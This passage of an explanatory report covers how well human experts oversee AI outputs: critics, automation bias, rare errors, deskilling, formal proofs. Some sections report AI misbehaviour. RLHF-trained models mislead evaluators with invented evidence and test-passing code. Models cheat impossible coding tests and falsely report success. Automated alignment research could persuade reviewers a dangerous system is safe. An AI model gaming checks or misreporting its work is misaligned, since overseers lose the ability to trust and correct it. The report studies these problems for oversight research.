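
Two of the models did better on a harder subset when told that one design was flawed, and better still when told the type of flaw. An overseer who knows what usually goes wrong in a field could probably help a critic find more errors by asking about those problems specifically. Human code reviewers likewise found far more vulnerabilities when told to focus on security.

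Experts sometimes prefer one plan to another even when neither contains a planted flaw. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, any one model's score could easily be off by ten percentage points.

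A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted on the forum LessWrong objects that neither the people nor the model had enough time. The commenter estimates that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and says the model wrote little and could not search the web. More effort might well change both results.

A critic can also agree with researchers and still be wrong. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only an estimated 53% of the time. If a critic calls a research plan unpromising, an overseer who then asks two experts could easily get two different answers.

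### Five claims and two overseers

Suppose a critic reviews an AI-written discharge summary for a patient with arthritis and returns five claims:

- The methotrexate should be once weekly, not once daily. This is real.
- The summary leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy. This is also real.
- There is no follow-up appointment. This is false, because the last paragraph gives one.
- The dose of 20 mg is too high even once a week. This is false.
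- The folic acid serves no purpose and should stop. This is false, because doctors prescribe it to reduce the side effects of methotrexate.

Anyone who can read can settle the claim about the appointment. Checking the claim about the allergy requires access to the patient's record. The overseer has to know how doctors use methotrexate, or take the time to look it up, to judge the claim about folic acid.

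Overseer A accepts 90% of real flaws and 10% of false ones, while Overseer B accepts 60% and 40%. The table gives averages over many summaries like this one, assuming that each false claim an overseer accepts adds a new error to the summary.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws corrected | 1.8 of 2 | 1.2 of 2 |
| New errors introduced | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Errors left in the summary | 0.5 | 2.0 |
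| d′ for judging claims | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Errors left with a stricter critic | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Overseer B leaves as many errors as there were at the start, though not the same ones. Someone who accepted every claim would correct both real flaws and introduce three new errors. The table counts all errors equally, which is unrealistic, since a daily dose of methotrexate can kill while a second follow-up appointment is only a nuisance. B's review could still be worthwhile if B reliably accepted the claim about methotrexate.

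The last row assumes a stricter critic that reports only one of the real flaws and one false flaw. This critic is worse for A, who could have dealt with the longer list, but slightly better for B. A hospital that switches to a more sensitive critic could therefore need better overseers to benefit from it.

Nobody has measured these rates for overseers who work with the critics of 2026. The experiments by Litvak, Ghafouri, Zhang and Beheshti, Ebadian and colleagues, and Baig and colleagues tested the AI systems without a person checking their claims. The older OpenAI experiments suggest that people can remove some false claims, but the critics' claims may become harder to judge as the work under review becomes more advanced.

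### When the critic finds nothing

When an AI critic lists no errors, the overseer still cannot assume that the output is correct. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could recognise poor answers without pointing out what was wrong with them. Trębacz and colleagues warn that programmers may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Evidence from the Nottingham mammography readers suggests that this worry is justified. When they used an AI tool, they found fewer of the cancers it had missed than when they worked without it.

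Using the same model to write and to review could make this worse. The critic studied by Trębacz and colleagues caught a larger share of known problems in code written by people than in code written by the model it was based on. The test covered only problems that people had already confirmed, and the two sets of code may have differed in other ways, so the result does not prove that the critic shares the writer's blind spots. But it is a good reason to use a different model, or a program with fixed rules, for at least part of the review.

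Skill at finding errors without help still matters, but mainly for the errors that critics miss. Suppose critics find 93 of 100 errors. If an overseer working without help finds 30 errors, all among those 93, the overseer's search adds nothing. Another overseer who finds only ten, including five of the seven that the critics missed, is much more useful if both overseers judge the critics' claims equally well.

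To notice omissions, an overseer can list what a complete output should contain before reading the critic's comments. For a discharge summary, the list might include the diagnosis, allergies, how often the patient takes each medicine, and the blood tests to arrange. A clerk could compare the summary with the list, but someone who knows how to treat the patient has to write the list.

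## What can an expert still check when the AI is better than the expert?

People who correct an AI system that outperforms them at a task tend to make its results worse. They can still usefully check whether the system had the right information and answered the right question. In mathematics, a program can check most of the rest, but medicine, law and research planning have no such program.

### Who is better at the task?

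*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two average scores in standard deviations.

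Teams of a person and an AI did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review used an AI with 73% accuracy on several tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They recognised fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

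Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI, which fits both examples. In over 95% of the human-AI systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Most oversight rules are written for this same arrangement.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and few involved generative AI. A newer synthesis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis* covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never measured the AI by itself.

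The 2024 finding that a strong expert does better with help from a weaker AI than alone now looks less secure, because the evidence for it comes mainly from older systems. In newer experiments, AI help improved people's results by a wide margin when the AI was stronger than they were, but not when they were stronger than the AI. However, AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for the synthesis of these newer experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

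### A fixed standard of competence and a changing system

An overseer can catch some errors and still lower a system's accuracy by overruling correct answers. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and the overseer reverses every answer they flag. If the system's accuracy is a, the overseer's detection rate is h and their false alarm rate is f, the final accuracy is:

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The table applies this to an overseer who flags 60% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones.

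| System alone | System with this overseer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.0% | +8.0 |
| 90% | 91.5% | +1.5 |
| 96% | 93.6% | −2.4 |
| 98% | 94.3% | −3.7 |

The overseer does more harm than good once the system is right more than about 92% of the time. A hospital could appoint this person for good reasons and receive a better version of the software two years later. The overseer could then make the results worse, even though their skill and licence had not changed.

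A competence requirement that ignores how good the system is sets the same standard in all these situations. California's rule for health insurers requires the same kind of professional whether the software is wrong in one case in five or one in 500. The EU AI Act's requirement of "necessary competence" is more flexible, because what is necessary could depend on the system. If it does, an employer would have to reconsider its choice of overseer after a major update.

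Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, however. With the 98% system, this overseer is still worth having if accepting a wrong answer is more than about four times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, as it easily is when the wrong answer is a daily dose of methotrexate.

The hospital could also require the overseer to phone the prescriber after flagging a dose, instead of rewriting it. A false alarm would then waste a few minutes but leave the correct dose in place. With somebody reliable to phone, the overseer would need only enough knowledge to suspect an error, even if the system is better at choosing doses.

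### Why the remaining errors are harder to see

As developers fix the errors that people find, a growing share of the remaining errors are hard to find. Suppose a system makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and an overseer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, or 78 in all. The developers then fix those 78. Of the 22 errors that remain, 14 are subtle, so if the overseer were tested again, their detection rate would fall from 78% to about 52%. Users would still be better off, because about 11 errors would get past the overseer instead of 22.

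Training can make this worse if it rewards whatever people approve of. Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), much as OpenAI trained CriticGPT. This method rewards outputs that a second model predicts people will rate highly, so a wrong answer can earn a high score if it looks right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how people judged two small models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long texts from the QuALITY reading test and argued for its answers. Its evaluators were 35 freelancers experienced in reading and question-answering, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. The other model wrote Python programs. Its evaluators were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. Neither group knew which version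 of the model it was judging, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

The study used two rewards for the reading task, one that imitated people's ratings of similar answers and one that imitated the preferences of visitors to a chatbot-comparison website. The table converts the results into detection rates for questions that both versions of the model got wrong, and counts undecided evaluators as having flagged the answer.

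| Task and reward | Detection rate before training | After | Incorrect verdicts on all outputs, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 70.4% | 52.1% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models at either task, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs. The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, including invented statistics, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the code often passed. In one case, its program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to see.

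Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the decline. When the researchers rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the choice of reward caused the problem, and that developers can largely avoid it where they have a reliable way to check answers.

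Both models were tiny by current standards. The programming reward came from two simple tests chosen to mimic how evaluators worked, rather than from people's ratings. Three minutes is far too short to read the whole text, so readers with more time might have been fooled less often. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, so their experiment cannot show whether a specialist would have been harder to fool.

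### Will AI errors be unlike human ones?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute go further in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They discuss plans to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. They argue that such research could convince its reviewers that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Some of the claims in their argument have much more support than others.

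The best-supported claim is that training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Wen and colleagues observed this in an experiment, though with small models, short tasks and hurried evaluators. Nobody has shown how large the effect is for a research paper that specialists review for a week.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect "alien mistakes", which people would not make and so might not look for. Their example is an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model can see what the test is about. This is plausible, but they report no measurements of how often reviewers miss such errors. Strange mistakes can also be easier to notice, and they may be most dangerous before reviewers learn that they exist. Lawyers seldom invent court cases, so the first invented citations from ChatGPT caught people off guard,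 but anyone who knows about the problem can now check for it in a minute.

The claim that errors are alien is also in tension with the claim that they are convincing, because errors that survive by convincing people will tend to look normal. An error could be both, like the leak through a file name, but evidence for one property is not evidence for the other.

Another claim is that AI systems' errors will be correlated, because copies of a model share the same training. Correlated errors can make it much more likely that a whole set of studies is misleading. If ten studies each have a 20% chance of being misleading and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. There is a little evidence that AI systems' errors overlap, since the eleven AI reviewers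 that Litvak tested on psychology papers all missed the same seven omissions. But human scientists share assumptions too, as Bowkis and colleagues accept, and nobody has measured how much worse the problem is with AI.

The remaining claim, that future research may rest on arguments no human can follow, is a conjecture about systems more capable than people.

Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models misbehave. When given impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. But Bowkis and colleagues add that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. The figures are evidence that models make errors and misreport their work, but they don't show whether competent reviewers would miss these errors more often than human errors.

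Researchers could give the same reviewers AI-written and human-written research with known errors and compare how often they catch the errors in each. Bowkis and colleagues suggest drawing the material from completed projects whose results are too recent to be in a model's training data.

### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a program can sometimes check a proof for errors so that a person doesn't have to. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians usually leave this to software such as Lean because there are far too many steps to check by hand.

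Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the largest example so far. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Over 24 days, Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote it as 43.1 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line per second without stopping would need about 500 days to read them all.

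The formalization exposed many small errors in the published articles and 34 more serious discrepancies that the team had to resolve. One was a flaw in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they used a different argument. These problems had remained in the published record despite decades of reading by experts.

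Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its Claude model took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was working on his own formal proof, compiled the code and ran a separate checking program on it. He confirms in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that it passed.

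Buzzard also mentions that the main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more, and that an earlier formal proof covers the smaller ones. A traditional reviewer would have to notice this gap and check that it was filled. Lean does not accept the full theorem while any exponent is missing, so the overseer doesn't have to know about the gap.

The overseer still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone writes a theorem about numbers that are both greater than 10 and less than 5. Lean will accept almost any conclusion about them, because no such numbers exist. This mistake is easy to spot in one line but much harder when the contradiction lies in definitions spread over several files.

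The expertise needed to check a formal statement depends on the statement, not on the length of its proof. A good school student could check the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, since it involves only whole numbers and powers. The classification of finite simple groups lists 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups. Checking its formal statement means confirming that the Lean definition of each group describes the right object, and many of those definitions will need a group theorist to check them.

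People must also check that the file has no hidden assumptions or unfinished steps. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends several tests for AI-written Lean code before anyone relies on it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and according to the post, nobody had yet run these tests on them systematically. Lean itself has had a bug that affected its reliability. These checks need someone who knows Lean well, but that person may know little about the theorem.

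A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying article is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to its written proof. Lean can verify one proof of a theorem while the article gives a different proof that contains a mistake. An overseer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the difference, but it matters to a mathematician who hopes to reuse the written argument.

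### Medicine, law and research strategy

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, while deciding what a group of experiments implies is a fuzzy one. Much professional work combines the two.

A program could check that a discharge summary gives the same dose as the prescription, but not whether the patient should be on methotrexate at all. If the doctor prescribes it and the arthritis improves, nobody learns what another drug would have done. Researchers can compare the two drugs in many patients, but such a trial takes years, and the hospital may have replaced its AI system by then.

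In law, the strength of an argument depends on how a judge responds to it. The ruling may come a year after the brief, and winning doesn't prove that the brief used the best argument.

Expert judgment is a limited standard for research strategy. The researchers in the *TASTE* experiment often disagreed with one another, so a model with better judgment than theirs could look worse for departing from their verdict. Events sometimes settle such disputes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot safely wait for this kind of correction, because researchers might discover the mistake only after someone has released a dangerous system.

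Experts in these fields can still check what information the system was given. Suppose a patient's daughter tells a nurse that her father often confuses the days of the week. This matters a great deal for a drug he must take only on Tuesdays, but the AI system cannot allow for it if nobody entered it in the record. The nurse can catch this problem even if the system is better at choosing medicines. Experts can also check whether the output answers the question the patient or client asked.

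This suggests giving people and AI different parts of a task instead of having a person redo the AI's work. The evidence for this is thin but mildly encouraging. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain was not significant (g = 0.22, confidence interval −0.42 to 0.87). In the 2026 synthesis, teams that divided the work did better relative to the stronger partner, but the experiments differed in many other ways that could explain this.

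### Showing that an author understands the work

A person can write a correct proof without understanding it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has checked, but he describes this as basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows such a result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

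The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted rules for its 2027 meeting in response to this concern. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools now let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers worry about being flooded with papers and about speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own results.

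STOC's *Call for Papers* requires each paper to contain proofs that let readers fully verify its main claims. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantive use. All listed authors must be human and take full responsibility for the contents. The organisers publish the submissions with the authors' names, and nobody may be listed on more than five submissions.

Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and editing but not to give the talk, which should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

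The rules don't require a degree or university post. Students and professors meet the requirement in the same way, by explaining a proof, so the video tests knowledge of one piece of work more directly than a credential would. The videos also take fairly little time to assess. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Watching every video once would take roughly 560 to 830 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members.

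A recorded talk is still a weak test of understanding, because nobody can interrupt it. An author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote and be lost at the first unexpected question, which is the problem the organisers describe. A short live interview would be harder to rehearse for, though arranging one for each of 1,665 papers would take much more work. Being able to explain a proof also doesn't mean being able to find a mistake in it, since an author could clearly and sincerely explain an argument that contains a wrong step.

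## Can the ability to catch AI errors be trained, and does it last?

Qualified people cope better with AI errors when something indicates which answers to doubt, and probably when they form their own view before seeing the AI's. There is little evidence that training gives them a lasting ability to cope with these errors unaided. Their ability can also fall while their qualifications stay the same, because errors become rare or because the AI takes over the work that kept them in practice.

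### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. In three of the cases, the recommendations contained serious planted errors. All the physicians had AI training, which the trial's registry entry defines as at least ten hours of instruction in using ChatGPT or a similar model.

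One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average assessment of three AI models from different families.

Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher in the group with warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points per case. Planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the earlier trial of AI-literate doctors, so the warnings may have recovered roughly half of the loss, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

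The trial tested both warnings together, so it cannot show which one helped. A reasoning score also does not measure how many errors the physicians noticed or how often they rejected good advice.

The warnings support physicians rather than train them, because the traffic light marks suspect answers and physicians have less need to spot them on their own. Nothing in the result suggests that physicians would do better once the light was gone. The light would also fail whenever the three other models shared ChatGPT's mistake, just as the AI reviewers of psychology papers shared some mistakes. A green light next to a wrong answer could do harm.

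### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A hospital can also have physicians make a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* describes an experiment in which physicians thought aloud while diagnosing. Some saw the AI's advice with the clinical information, some saw it only after an initial diagnosis, and some had no AI. Those who diagnosed first were the most accurate, and those without AI were the least. Those who diagnosed first also processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong.

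*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage among 70 US physicians. The trial used a customised version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnoses with the physician's and commented on both. Physicians scored 85% when the AI gave its diagnoses first and 82% when they gave theirs first, but the difference was not significant. Those who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

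But the trial had no planted errors. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, compared with 75% for physicians without it, so someone could have done very well by copying its answers. Although the trial is good evidence about accuracy with a strong system, it is therefore poor evidence about whether people can catch that system's mistakes.

It also exposed a problem with having physicians answer first. Physicians in that group pasted their answers into the system before it gave its own, and the AI tended to agree with them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should make sure that neither the physician nor the AI sees the other's answer before giving its own.

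The overseer need not see the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the model had got wrong. Showing people the model's leading answers clearly helped on the questions it had got right but gave no meaningful benefit on the others. This pattern did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. Dividing questions this way could work when the parts are clear, such as checking whether a contract contains five required clauses, but it is harder to see how to divide up a prognosis.

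### Practice with known errors

Training in error detection has a modest record. The benefit for the *BMJ*'s peer reviewers was small and no longer significant after six months.

Feedback during practice might work better than a workshop, because people can abandon a bad rule as soon as it fails. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants picked which of two texts an AI had written. They were right 55.4% of the time without feedback and 65.1% with it. A few people without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they had settled on a mistaken strategy that nobody corrected. However, spotting a machine's style is a different skill from spotting a false statement, since the methotrexate error would look the same whether a doctor or a language model had written it.

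Lessons about a particular model's weaknesses can backfire. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), researchers taught people the patterns in a language model's failures and then asked them to predict where it would fail. Accuracy improved in ten subjects and declined in four. A rule such as "the model is bad at arithmetic" can lead someone to doubt sums the model got right, and the rule may no longer hold after the model's next update.

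Practice with errors can also make people warier without making them more discerning. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI diagram-drawing tool that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its diagrams. People used the tool less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. If training only made an overseer more distrustful of the system, their detection rate and false alarm rate would both rise, possibly with no change in d′.

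### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists have studied rare targets mostly in visual search, where people look for something in an image, such as a weapon in a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Specialists show the same pattern. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The 14 radiologists, all certified and with 5 to 30 years' experience, knew about the study but did not recognise the inserted cases. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer.

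| | Normal screening, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers during normal screening. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible.

The comparison can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of reading in a laboratory rather than a clinic. Evans and colleagues say they could not have raised the share of cancers to 50% in a real clinic without the radiologists noticing. They doubt that motivation explains the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's life is at stake. But a laboratory reader knows that a false alarm will not send anyone for a biopsy, which makes it easier to flag a doubtful case.

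The main explanation is that people shift their decision threshold, the amount of evidence they need before flagging something. A vague suspicion is worth following up if half of all summaries contain an error, but if only one in 500 does, most such suspicions are wrong and people learn to ignore them. They may also stop searching sooner.

The overseer from the first section catches 60% of wrong summaries, wrongly flags 5% of correct ones and has a d′ of 1.9. Suppose the system improves until only 20 of 10,000 summaries are wrong, and the overseer becomes stricter and catches only 40% of them. With the same d′, the false alarm rate falls to about 1.6%. The overseer now catches 8 errors instead of 12 but raises about 160 false alarms instead of 499, so colleagues might well think the overseer has improved.

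Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. People became much less willing to report a target when targets were rare (Hedges' g = −1.80), but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not change significantly. The shift did not differ significantly between professionals and novices, so there is no sign that a radiologist's training prevents it. The true effect is probably smaller than 1.80, because small studies reported the largest shifts, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

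Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because they produce similar results. If the overseer in the example daydreamed through a third of the summaries and approved all of those, the detection rate would fall from 60% to 40% and the false alarm rate from 5% to about 3%, which also looks like the overseer becoming more cautious about flagging errors. But an overseer who is too cautious needs to act on weaker suspicions, while one whose mind wanders needs shorter shifts or more varied work.

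Caruso and colleagues also found that immediate feedback on every case made the shift larger. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that no target was present, which teaches people not to expect one. This complicates the case for practice with feedback, because a program that told an overseer "correct" after each approved summary could make them miss more errors.

Concentrating the practice may work better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets, including having them respond more slowly or work in pairs. The only one that worked inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between longer periods of rare targets without feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. For an overseer, the equivalent might be ten minutes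 of summaries full of planted errors before each shift. This would take little time to try, but a result from searching images may not carry over to reading text.

Mixing known cases into the normal workload is a less promising way to raise detection. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, it did not make screening more sensitive than having two people read each image.

### Endoscopists who got used to AI

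During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals now use AI to mark suspicious areas. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how using AI affected endoscopists' work without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced such a system.

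According to Sánchez, the study covered 19 experienced endoscopists and 1,443 colonoscopies. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

As Sánchez points out, the study was observational, so the patients, the season or some other change at the centres could explain part of the fall. The fall remained after statistical adjustment for known differences (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

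A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
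|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group. Those doctors were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

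Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. At a hospital that keeps its AI switched on, endoscopists would be in the same situation as the Polish ones, so the loss could persist. They would still need to search for themselves to find the polyps that the AI fails to mark.

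### Programmers who let AI write the code

Endoscopists can lose a skill they once had. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* is named for another possibility, that beginners who rely on AI never acquire the skill.

Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, an unfamiliar Python library, with or without an AI assistant. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (Cohen's d = 0.74) and did not complete the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an overseer most needs. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

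More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, and the group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. How people used the assistant seemed to matter more:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions, then let it take over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
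| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny. The participants also chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers might have scored well whichever one they chose. The quiz came straight after the tasks and tested knowledge of one library. It did not test whether people could catch errors in AI-written code, or whether the gap would remain after a month of using Trio at work.

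Other experiments suggest the problem extends beyond one library. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved people's immediate results but lowered their results when they later worked without it (d ≈ −0.42). The harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. In another experiment, with 120 people, those who studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

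### AI help that teaches

Training with AI can also improve people's later work without it. In a cancer diagnosis experiment described in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had AI help only during training later identified 74.7% of positive cases on their own, while those who had AI help only during the later task identified 70.6%. The difference was small but statistically significant.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, likewise report that endoscopists who had trained with AI had better results later. Their study looked back at only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could account for the better results.

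These results are consistent with the losses described above if people learn from AI when it shows them something they then have to understand or find for themselves, and lose skill when it does the work for them. A trainee who marks the polyps first and then compares them with the AI's marks gets hundreds of corrections a week, while one who waits for the AI's marks gets very little practice at searching. This explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis, because the evidence for it comes largely from people who chose how to use the AI.

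### Licences granted once

A licence records what someone could do when they took the examination. It doesn't change if the holder becomes less ready to flag errors because errors have become rare, or if the holder stops doing the work unaided. Years of experience are no better a guide, because they keep accumulating in both cases. An endoscopist with twenty years' experience may have spent the last five watching for the AI's marks.

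Given these findings, an old certificate is weak evidence of how well someone detects errors today. The findings don't show that licensed professionals generally lose their skills, because the Polish result may be partly a coincidence of timing and the Norwegian endoscopists kept their skills.

Even a recent test can overstate an overseer's ability if errors are more common in the test than in everyday work. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues found 88% of cancers in a session where half the cases had cancer, but only 70% of the same cancers in their daily work, where cancer is much rarer.

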